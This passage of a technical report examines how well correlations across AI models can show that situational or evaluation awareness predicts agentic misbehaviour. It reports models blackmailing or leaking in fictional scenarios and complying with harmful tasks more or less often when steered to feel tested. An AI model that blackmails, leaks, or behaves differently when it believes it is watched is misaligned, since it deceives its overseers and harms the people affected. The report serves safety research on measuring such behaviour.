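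Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 MMLU questions and concluded that the total score reflects recall of facts more than reasoning. Choosing the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics. However, the text features they used to measure reasoning demands and factual obscurity explained less than 4% of the variation in question difficulty. Ability on the science and mathematics questions also correlated at 0.965 with ability on the rest. The MMLU total is therefore a good control for ability on either part of the test, at least across models as varied as theirs, which ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters.

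Skill at long tasks with tools is a more serious omission. Wang and colleagues found that their capability score correlated at 0.60 with success on τ²-bench, where agents carry out multi-step customer service tasks. Suppose this agentic skill, rather than knowledge, were the common cause, correlating at 0.8 with precursor scores and at 0.6 with misbehavior. Controlling for a knowledge score that correlates with agentic skill at 0.60 would only reduce the correlation between precursor scores and misbehavior from 0.48 to 0.38. A researcher would report that most of the association survived adjustment for capability, even though agentic skill explained all of it.

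The correlation of 0.60 probably understates how closely knowledge and agentic skill are related, because each model attempted only 40 tasks, once each. The tasks were also all of one type. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by including agent benchmarks in the capability score, but this risks overcontrol.

### When the precursor and capability are nearly the same

Collinearity is a strong correlation between two predictors, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Almost all the information about the precursor's own effect comes from models whose precursor scores are unusually high or low for their capability. If precursor scores and capability have a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of the variance in precursor scores remains after removing capability. About half of that remainder is noise if the precursor test has a reliability of 0.95.

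Collinearity between the precursor score and capability makes the partial correlation smaller for a given effect, and so harder to detect. It doesn't widen the partial correlation's confidence interval, which depends on the number of models. In every row of the table, raising the precursor score by one standard deviation at a fixed level of capability raises misbehavior by 0.3 standard deviations, and capability correlates with misbehavior at 0.6. The last column gives the number of independent models needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

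| Correlation between precursor and capability | Partial correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | about 70 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | about 150 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | about 570 |

Small errors in the raw correlation also matter more when the precursor score correlates strongly with capability. If that correlation is 0.95 and capability correlates with misbehavior at 0.6, a raw correlation of 0.57 between precursor and misbehavior gives a partial correlation of zero. A raw correlation of 0.62 gives 0.20, and one of 0.52 gives −0.20. If the precursor correlated with capability at only 0.5, the same change of 0.05 would move the partial correlation by 0.07.

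A noisy or narrow capability score leaves a false association that makes the precursor look useful, while collinearity can hide a real effect and make the precursor look useless. A study can have both problems at once, and readers can't tell from its partial correlation alone which is larger.

### Adjusted results for agent-safety benchmarks

The most detailed attempt to adjust agent-safety results for capability is an audit by Wang and colleagues, published in July 2026. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks and compared the scores with three other outcomes. The models came from nine developers and all dated from 2024 or 2025.

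In the first benchmark, R-Judge, models label 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests resistance to hidden malicious instructions, and AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The fourth, AgentDojo, also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed it, which is too few to support a conclusion.

The first of the three outcomes was task success on τ²-bench. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. This outcome is the closest to misaligned behavior, and it varied widely. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%. The third was resistance to 50 forbidden requests, each in three jailbreak versions.

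The analysis adjusted for capability by converting every score to ranks, fitting lines that predicted the ranks from capability, and calculating the Spearman correlation between the residuals. It tested significance by shuffling the outcome residuals 99,999 times and counting how often the shuffled data produced a correlation as large as the observed one.

Higher scores are always better or safer. The first row of the table shows ordinary correlations with capability, and the other rows show partial correlations adjusted for capability. Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

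| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, safe records labeled correctly | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, both kinds weighted equally | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

More capable models did better at ordinary tasks but tended to blackmail and leak more. Among the 20 models with both results, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with doing well at ordinary tasks and −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The difference between the two correlations is one of the audit's firmer findings, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.48. The −0.44 correlation by itself is less certain, with an interval from −0.85 to 0.09.

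None of the adjusted associations with blackmail and leaking was significant. This is weak support for the fourth premise, because the audit had little chance of detecting a moderate association. If the true partial correlation were 0.4, a study of 18 models would have only about a 35% chance of finding it significant. The true value would have to be about 0.62 for that chance to reach 80%. The interval for the estimate of 0.37 runs from −0.16 to 0.74 after allowing for similarities between models from the same developer.

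The misbehavior measure was also noisy. Models' results in the blackmail scenarios agreed only moderately with their results in the leaking scenarios, which gives a reliability of about 0.70. Noise in an outcome weakens its correlations. Correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.37 to about 0.47 but wouldn't make the estimate any more certain.

### An association that survives

Only the partial correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, 0.72, was clearly significant. Shuffled data would produce one as large about once in 2,000 times. The result held for all three types of jailbreak, with partial correlations of 0.44, 0.70 and 0.62.

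Capability was barely correlated with jailbreak resistance in these models (0.08), so adjusting for it could remove almost nothing. The result shows that two safety measures can be related for reasons other than capability. But the objection concerns cases where capability strongly affects both measures, and the result doesn't show that an association would remain after adjustment in those cases.

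AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, so incompetence could explain part of the result. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the rate at which models refused the tasks. The partial correlation was nearly as high, at 0.67, so failed attempts are probably not the main explanation. AgentHarm scores were also unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests, which suggests that the safer models weren't refusing everything.

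The strength of the association is uncertain. An interval based on resampling developers runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the estimate would fall to 0.46 and the interval would include zero.

### How close these tests are to precursor tests

None of the benchmarks in the audit measures situational awareness or strategic reasoning. InjecAgent and AgentHarm test how agents behave, so their scores are not precursor scores. R-Judge comes closer to measuring a precursor because it tests whether a model can recognize risky conduct, which a model may need to do to know which of its own actions a monitor would flag. But a model can recognize that a recorded action is unsafe without knowing anything about its own circumstances.

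If risk recognition were a precursor that made misbehavior more likely, its partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking would be negative. Both R-Judge figures are positive, though the one that weights safe and unsafe records equally is close to zero.

Rearranging the formula also gives an estimate of the raw correlation behind this second figure. Equal-weighted accuracy on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.71 and with GPQA at 0.49, so its correlation with the capability score was probably around 0.6. A partial correlation of 0.04 then implies a raw correlation of roughly −0.24 between R-Judge accuracy and avoiding blackmail and leaking. Models that were better at recognizing risk would have misbehaved slightly more, and adjusting for capability would have removed the association. The objection predicts this pattern, but with 20 models a correlation of −0.24 could easily be chance.

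The other R-Judge figure may reflect a model's tendency to label records unsafe rather than its ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. A model that labels everything unsafe gets all the unsafe records right and all the safe ones wrong. Among the 18 models that completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, the partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking was 0.41 for accuracy on safe records and −0.46 for accuracy on unsafe ones. These opposite signs suggest that the labeling tendency drives the correlation. With both accuracies weighted equally, the partial correlation was 0.19.

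R-Judge's official score, called F1, rewards this habit. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the proportion of unsafe records (π) is 0.527, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Precursor tests with yes-or-no answers could have the same flaw. A model that labels every conversation a test would catch all the real tests, and its F1 score would suggest evaluation awareness that it doesn't have.

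### Results that change with the models

Several of the audit's correlations changed a great deal as Wang and colleagues added models. With seven models, those that labeled more of R-Judge's safe records correctly did worse on AgentHarm, and the correlation of −0.64 suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between MMLU and accuracy on safe records fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

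The adjusted association between R-Judge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaking also weakened, from 0.41 among the 18 models with full results to 0.23 among all 25 eligible models after the researchers added new ones. They had set 0.30 in advance as the minimum for continuing, so they ran no further models on R-Judge.

With further testing, the correlation between capability and blackmail or leaking weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 in 40 models. The prediction before the last batch was that the estimate would be between −0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate was in that range, but its interval, from −0.54 to 0.22, included −0.44. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance strengthened from 0.08 to 0.34 in 41 models. Both changes could be due to chance.

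The enlarged set includes six developers with at least four models each, enough to roughly estimate the correlation between capability and safety among each developer's models.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
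| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Weighted average | 0.26 | −0.14 | |

The averages are near zero because strong correlations in opposite directions cancel out. The individual figures are very rough, since four models in random order would produce a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve. But if the differences between developers are real, they are a problem for any partial correlation across all the models. The method fits one line relating capability to misbehavior. If more capable models behave better at OpenAI and worse at Mistral, that line will be nearly flat, and both trends will remain in the residuals. A precursor score that also rose with capability could then appear to predict good behavior at one developer and bad behavior at another, even after the adjustment.

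### Situational awareness at equal capability

No published study appears to have correlated situational awareness with agentic misbehavior across models and then adjusted for general capability. Making that adjustment with a partial correlation requires the three pairwise correlations between awareness, misbehavior and capability. For the Situational Awareness Dataset, researchers seem to have published only the correlation with capability, a moderate correlation with MMLU that Uuk and colleagues discuss. *AM-Bench* looked for awareness in the reasoning of ten models and found that they could misbehave without being fully aware of their situation, but it did not adjust for capability.

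The nearest adjusted result concerns evaluation awareness and model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. To see how much wording changed compliance, they also gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests in several versions, including one that presented the request as hypothetical and one that warned that a grader would assess the answer.

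Models that were better at spotting evaluations tended to be less affected by the wording, with a Spearman correlation of −0.79. The correlation was −0.77 after adjusting for the log of parameter count. It was −0.74 among only the models trained to follow instructions, so a simple difference between models with and without that training doesn't explain it.

This is good evidence that an association with evaluation awareness can remain after adjusting for model size. But size is a weak proxy for capability when models come from seven families with different training. Size was also only weakly related to evaluation awareness, so adjusting for it could not have changed the association much. The study also did not measure agentic misbehavior. A model that complied with every harmful request, however it was worded, would count as unaffected by the wording.

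The result may also depend on how researchers measure evaluation awareness. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness and its effects, and only one of the 15 correlations between them, the −0.79, was significant. Models' skill at spotting evaluation transcripts did not correlate significantly (−0.18) with their performance on a test that separated a prompt's purpose from its format. Some models that did well on the transcripts did no better than guessing on the second test, so they had probably learned to recognize the format of benchmarks. A study of scheming precursors could therefore find a strong partial correlation with one test of evaluation awareness and none with another.

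For agentic misbehavior itself, the closest study is by Huang and colleagues. Their combined score for motive, capability and evasion correlated at 0.84 with failure rates across 13 models, without adjustment for general capability. By the partial correlation formula, general capability would have to correlate at about 0.92 with both the combined score and the failure rate to reduce the partial correlation to zero. If it correlated at 0.7 with both, the partial correlation would still be 0.69. With 13 models, however, the confidence interval for the 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. If the true correlation were 0.54, general capability would only have to correlate at about 0.73 with both to explain it.

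Even a high partial correlation for the combined score would not be evidence about situational awareness, because awareness is only one of the score's 13 components. Huang and colleagues measured awareness separately with two tests. In one, models identified which stage of development or use an input or log came from. In the other, models looked for monitoring scripts among the files in their working environment. Huang and colleagues also measured several capabilities, including software engineering, in the same models, so they could calculate the missing correlation between awareness and failure rates at equal capability. With 13 models, that correlation would have to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant.

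## Few models, and related ones

A correlation across models depends on the model panel, the set of models that researchers test. Most panels in this field have between 8 and 40 models, many of them closely related. The small number of models and the similarities among them both make a correlation less certain than it looks.

### How little a small panel shows

The approximate 95% interval for an ordinary correlation uses the same conversion as for a partial correlation, but the margin is 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models. The table shows the interval around an observed correlation of 0.6 and the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant.

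| Number of models | 95% interval around 0.6 | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.85 to 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.20 |

With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to very strongly positive. Estimating it to within about 0.1 would take about 160 models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which measured how consistently four models refused harmful requests, found that the most consistent model also refused least often. It cautions that a pattern in four models may reflect differences between model families.

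Significant results from small panels also tend to be exaggerated. If the true correlation between a precursor and misbehavior is 0.3, a study of eight models can find a significant positive correlation only if the correlation it observes is more than twice the true one. If there is no relation, eight models will still produce a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about 21% of the time, compared with about 2% for 20 models. A researcher who tries five unrelated precursor tests on the same eight models has about a 69% chance of finding at least one correlation that large. Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which disappeared with 18 models, may have been due to chance.

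Giving each model more tasks makes its score more precise but doesn't add any models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and limits some of its conclusions to those six, regardless of how many responses each gave.

### Why models resemble one another

The intervals in the table assume that the models are independent. But developers often build new models from old ones, and related models tend to behave alike.

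The most closely related models share a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared two Llama models, one of which appears to add image understanding to the other. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting them.

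Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes models from different companies related. DeepSeek, for example, trained several Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model, so each of them belongs to two families.

Developers also train on much of the same text. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, detected this from the models' outputs. They gave each model the opening characters of 128 texts and sampled what it would write next, 32 times per text. The similarity between two models is

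S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of samples in which each model wrote a particular continuation, and the sums run over all texts and continuations. S is 1 if the models write the same continuations equally often, and 0 if they have none in common. Yax and colleagues then used an algorithm from genetics to arrange 111 open and 45 closed models in family trees. Most models ended up near others of their own family. But OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model, from three different developers, were also close together. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

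Training recipes also spread between developers through publications and staff who change employers, but there is little evidence on how much this contributes to similarities between models. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of 305 models from 153 organizations and found previously undocumented relationships. Knowing who developed each model is therefore not enough to identify which models are related.

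### Similarity between developers

Models from competing developers also make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this while allowing for the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are right. Their measure extends a simpler one:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

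Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their agreement above chance is 0.09 out of a possible 0.18, which gives a score of 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version of this measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

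Kim and colleagues found the same trend. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Being from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. On a larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven points and sharing an architecture about eight.

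Treating pairs of models as independent observations overstates the precision of such results. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) built a family of 20 variants and compared all 190 pairs, but notes that the pairs aren't independent because each variant appears in 19 of them. The 349 models on Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard form more than 60,000 pairs, which aren't independent either.

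A correlation across models is less reliable when models in the same family have more similar scores than models from different families. Similar mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If every model misses the same questions, all the scores fall by the same amount and the correlation doesn't change.

### How many independent models a panel is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related models in a panel. Suppose a panel has n models in families of m models each. Let r_x be the correlation between the precursor scores of two models from the same family, and r_y the same correlation for misbehavior. Then

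variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × r_x × r_y

effective sample size = n / variance inflation

The formula follows from how a correlation is calculated. If both variables are standardized, the correlation is the average of the products xy over the models. If the variables are unrelated and the models are independent, the variance of this average is about 1/n. But if two models are relatives, their products have a covariance of r_x × r_y. Each model has m − 1 relatives, so the variance rises to about (1 + (m − 1) × r_x × r_y)/n.

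Suppose a panel has 20 models, four from each of five developers, and both variables have a within-family correlation of 0.6. The variance of the estimated correlation between the two variables is then inflated by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.36, or 2.08, so the panel gives about as much information as ten independent models. If the estimated correlation is 0.6, its 95% interval widens from 0.21 to 0.82 before the adjustment to about −0.07 to 0.90 after it. A significance test that treats the models as independent would give a false positive about 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

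| Within-family correlation on both variables | Variance inflation | Effective sample size of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 1.48 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 2.08 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.92 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 5 |

The formula multiplies the two within-family correlations, so there is no inflation if only one of the variables is correlated within families. Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. If both correlations are 0.6, the effective sample size is about ten when five developers supply four models each, but about eight when one developer supplies eight of the 20 models and the other four supply three each.

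A better-known formula gives much smaller numbers, but it measures how much is gained by pooling judges' votes, where an error that all the judges share never cancels out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label the same 1,000 items and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the same formula and got about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations. These figures don't mean that a correlation across nine models has only two models' worth of information.

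Few studies report the within-family correlations needed to use the formula for correlations. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 small models of known ancestry. It attributed 49% of the variation in how often safety training failed to the training data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to randomness in later training. These shares imply a correlation of about 0.81 between models with the same base model and 0.49 between models that share only their data.

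Model family can matter much less. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models under six conditions. Family accounted for 9% of the variance in accuracy, 8% in high-risk errors and 17% in dangerous overconfidence. Much of the variance came from the conditions, which a correlation across models would hold fixed. Excluding the variance from conditions and from their interaction with family, family accounts for roughly 16% to 31% of the rest. At that level, a panel of 20 models would lose only a few models' worth of information.

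For a partial correlation, the formula uses the within-family correlations that remain after adjusting for capability. In Wang and colleagues' audit, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking. If precursor scores clustered to the same degree, 20 models in groups of four would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones.

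AI judges can make the scores of related models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. If one AI judge grades both the precursor test and the agents' behavior, its leniency toward similar models will affect both scores and can create a correlation between them.

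### The same problem among societies, species and languages

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of customs in about 350 societies, arguing that certain marriage rules tended to go together. Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since societies can copy customs from neighbors or inherit them from common ancestors. Researchers still call this Galton's problem.

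The biologist Joseph Felsenstein described the equivalent problem for species in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). In his extreme example, 40 species descend from two ancestors, with 20 close relatives on each side. Two traits can correlate strongly across all 40 species because the two ancestors happened to differ in both, so the 40 data points are evidence of only one difference between two groups. The six invented models at the start of this report had the same structure.

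Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much allowing for ancestry can change a result. Across 1,182 languages, the number of distinct sounds in a language correlated at 0.39 with its number of speakers. When Jäger separated differences between language families from differences within them, the correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within. Jäger concludes that the two have no direct causal link, and that geography and historical accident probably explain the pattern.

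In another example, languages that put grammatical markers before the word stem also tend to use prepositions, with a correlation of 0.79 across 422 languages. A correlation remained after Jäger allowed for family and for a detailed tree of descent, at 0.73 between families and 0.35 within them. Relatedness is therefore a reason to reanalyze a correlation, but it isn't sufficient grounds for dismissing one.

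### Remedies and what they need

Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts correlates differences between related species instead of the species' own values. Two sibling species inherited the same starting point, so any difference between them arose after they split. The researcher records that difference, replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, and repeats this up the tree. With n species this gives n − 1 differences, which the researcher scales by the time over which they arose.

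Here is an invented example with two base models and two descendants of each.

| Model | Base model | Precursor score | Misbehavior rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | X | 30 | 6 |
| U | X | 40 | 5 |
| V | Y | 70 | 20 |
| W | Y | 80 | 19 |

The ordinary correlation between precursor score and misbehavior across the four models is 0.95. But within each pair of siblings, the model with the higher precursor score misbehaves slightly less, so only the difference between the two pairs' averages supports a positive relation. The correlation between the scaled differences is 0.86 if each base model is as far from the common origin as it is from its own descendants, and 0.66 if it is four times as far from the origin as from its descendants.

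The method therefore needs a tree with known branch lengths, and AI developers seldom publish enough information to draw one. Distillation also links models on separate branches, much as borrowing links separate languages, and a tree doesn't show these links. Yax and colleagues point out that the ancestors of living species are extinct, whereas a model such as Mistral 7B is often in the panel along with its descendants. The standard version of the method also assumes that traits drift at random, but developers train models not to misbehave.

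A simpler way to handle family-level effects is to subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and correlate what is left. This removes anything that a developer's models have in common, and comparing models released together also removes release date as a common cause. However, a developer with only one model contributes nothing to the correlation.

Published scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark, analyzed in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), illustrate the difficulty. The panel has 34 entries from ten developers, but two are versions of other entries run with a different amount of computation, and only four developers have three or more models. The correlation between the two scores was 0.72 overall and above 0.87 within each developer that had at least four models. But the slopes differed by a factor of five. A one-point gain in coding went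 with a gain of 1.15 points in science at Google and 0.23 at DeepSeek. Subtracting each developer's averages doesn't remove such differences in slope, and estimating a separate slope for each developer takes even more models.

Hierarchical models, the kind Jäger used, estimate how much families vary instead of removing their averages, so they can also use families with one member. But that variation is hard to estimate from a few developers. Even if researchers knew five developers' true averages, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between developers would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* has a similar problem with six models and treats its variance estimates as only indicative. Jäger adds that family effects treat Spanish as equally close to Greek and Portuguese. They would likewise treat two versions of one Claude model as no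 closer to each other than Claude models from different generations.

**Resampling whole developers.** Researchers can draw developers at random, with replacement, include all the models from each developer drawn, and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval that accounts for similarity among models from the same developer. Wang and colleagues used this method. Researchers don't need to know which models were derived from which, but the method assumes that developers are independent of one another, and it works best with dozens of them. Five developers give only 126 possible combinations, and any given developer is missing from about a third of the draws. Intervals from so few developers are often too narrow.

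**Leaving one developer out.** Researchers can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer each time. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) did this with 29 models from 17 families when studying whether translated benchmarks predict scores on benchmarks written in the original language. Four of its seven comparisons kept their direction and significance whichever family was left out, so no single family produced those four results. The repetitions don't give a confidence interval, because each kept at least 25 of the 29 models and so was bound to resemble the others.

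A stricter test leaves out a whole model family and predicts its scores. Yax and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from the similarities between models, leaving out one family at a time because related models can have very similar scores. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that predictions were usually worse for a missing family than for models left out individually. It also notes that the test can be too easy, because relatives whose names don't reveal their family stay in the data used for prediction.

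All these methods are limited by the small number of companies that develop the most capable models. Averaging each developer's results would avoid the problem of similarity among its models, but with five developers, the correlation between the averages would have to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant. More models from the same five companies would help with comparisons within developers but would add little information about differences between them.

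### Whether evaluation awareness grows with size

Two studies of evaluation awareness show how the choice of families can change a conclusion. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that awareness rises with model size as a power law:

awareness = c × (number of parameters)^b

The power law relating awareness to model size is based on 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. Under this law, each doubling of size multiplies awareness by the same factor.

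They measured awareness from the models' internal activity. At each layer, they took the average activity on prompts that suggested a test and subtracted the average on prompts that suggested real use. This difference is called a probe. They checked how well the probe separated 400 other prompts into tests and real use, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than one of the other kind. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each model's awareness score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

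The evidence for a general law is thin. The paper names only ten of the models in its main analysis: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS model. A family with two sizes can show only a rise or a fall, so most of the evidence about trends within families comes from Gemma 3, whose largest model was an outlier. The paper also gives no exponent or measure of fit. A power law can't continue indefinitely here, because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5.

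Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen models out of the main analysis because their results looked anomalous, and suggested the models might have seen evaluation data in training. They reported in an appendix that awareness did not rise with model size in Qwen 2.5. Leaving out a model family partly because of its unusual results makes a trend look more general than it is.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, with a similar probe and the same 400 prompts. It also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use.

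| Model | Parameters (billions) | Highest AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
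| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

The probe results go up and down in Qwen 2.5 and fall steadily in Gemma 2. Across all 11 models, size and AUROC have a Spearman correlation of −0.52, opposite in sign to what the power law predicts, but with so few models the interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.12. The fall in Gemma 2 is also weak evidence of a trend, because three results in random order would rise or fall steadily a third of the time.

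Manek also tested whether the models had memorized the prompts. When given the first 60% of a prompt, no model came close to reproducing the rest, and these prompts were less predictable to every model than similar ones from the same dataset. Simple memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Qwen results, although the models may have been trained on text about AI evaluations more generally.

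The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only model family that both tested, and neither found that awareness rose steadily with model size in that family. Manek also tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Awareness could rise with size in one version of Gemma and fall in another.

The scoring differed too. A probe that ranks the prompts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, separates them as well as one with an AUROC of 0.8, and Chaudhary and colleagues' measure gives both a score of 0.3. Manek recorded the highest AUROC, so a layer with a strong but reversed signal would score poorly. This could have lowered the figures for the larger Gemma 2 models, but it can't fully explain their decline, because their accuracy when asked directly also fell, from 0.770 to 0.507.

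Manek's results are good evidence against a law that holds in every family, but they don't rule out an average rise across many families, or a rise that appears only in models larger than Manek's largest, which had 32 billion parameters. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 models up to the same size and found only a weak relation between size and evaluation awareness.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of models. Among Manek's 11 models, the highest AUROC and accuracy when asked have a Spearman correlation of −0.26, so two studies could reach different conclusions if each used a different one as its precursor score. The two measures would also need different adjustments for capability. Within Qwen 2.5, size has a correlation of −0.09 with AUROC and 0.60 with accuracy when asked. If misbehavior also rose with size in that family, size could make misbehavior correlate positively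 with accuracy when asked, but hardly at all with AUROC.

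## Studies that hold capability fixed

Researchers can hold general capability constant, or nearly so, by comparing a model with itself under two conditions or with a copy that differs in one known way. They then don't have to estimate capability and correct for it.

### Steering a model's sense of being tested

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The kind of probe described earlier finds a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use. Steering pushes the activations along that direction while the model writes its response. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt stating that the model was talking to a real user and one stating that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

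v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

steered activations = activations + α × c × v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of v, c is the typical size of the model's activations, and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α moves the model toward the state it is in when a prompt mentions an evaluator. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so any systematic change in behavior comes from the push.

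Heidari and colleagues steered four models and had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. Steering toward the evaluator side raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Without steering, the probe barely predicted which prompts would draw such remarks, with correlations between -0.19 and 0.19 across six models. A weak correlation can therefore coexist with a causal effect, though at least 93.9% of the unsteered responses were rated zero, which left little to predict. The ratings measured what models wrote about being tested, not whether they misbehaved.

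Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, did measure harmful behavior. They built a probe from passages in which models reasoned about being tested, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken that kind of reasoning. All three models have about 32 billion parameters and are either Qwen models or built on them. The models received 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript with a document tool. In each pair, one version named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other named an obviously fictional one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

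| Model | Steering | Real institution (%) | Fictional institution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | none | 36.2 | 69.7 |
| QwQ | less aware | 28.8 | 53.0 |
| QwQ | more aware | 56.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | none | 20.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 | less aware | 41.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3 | more aware | 22.2 | 42.2 |
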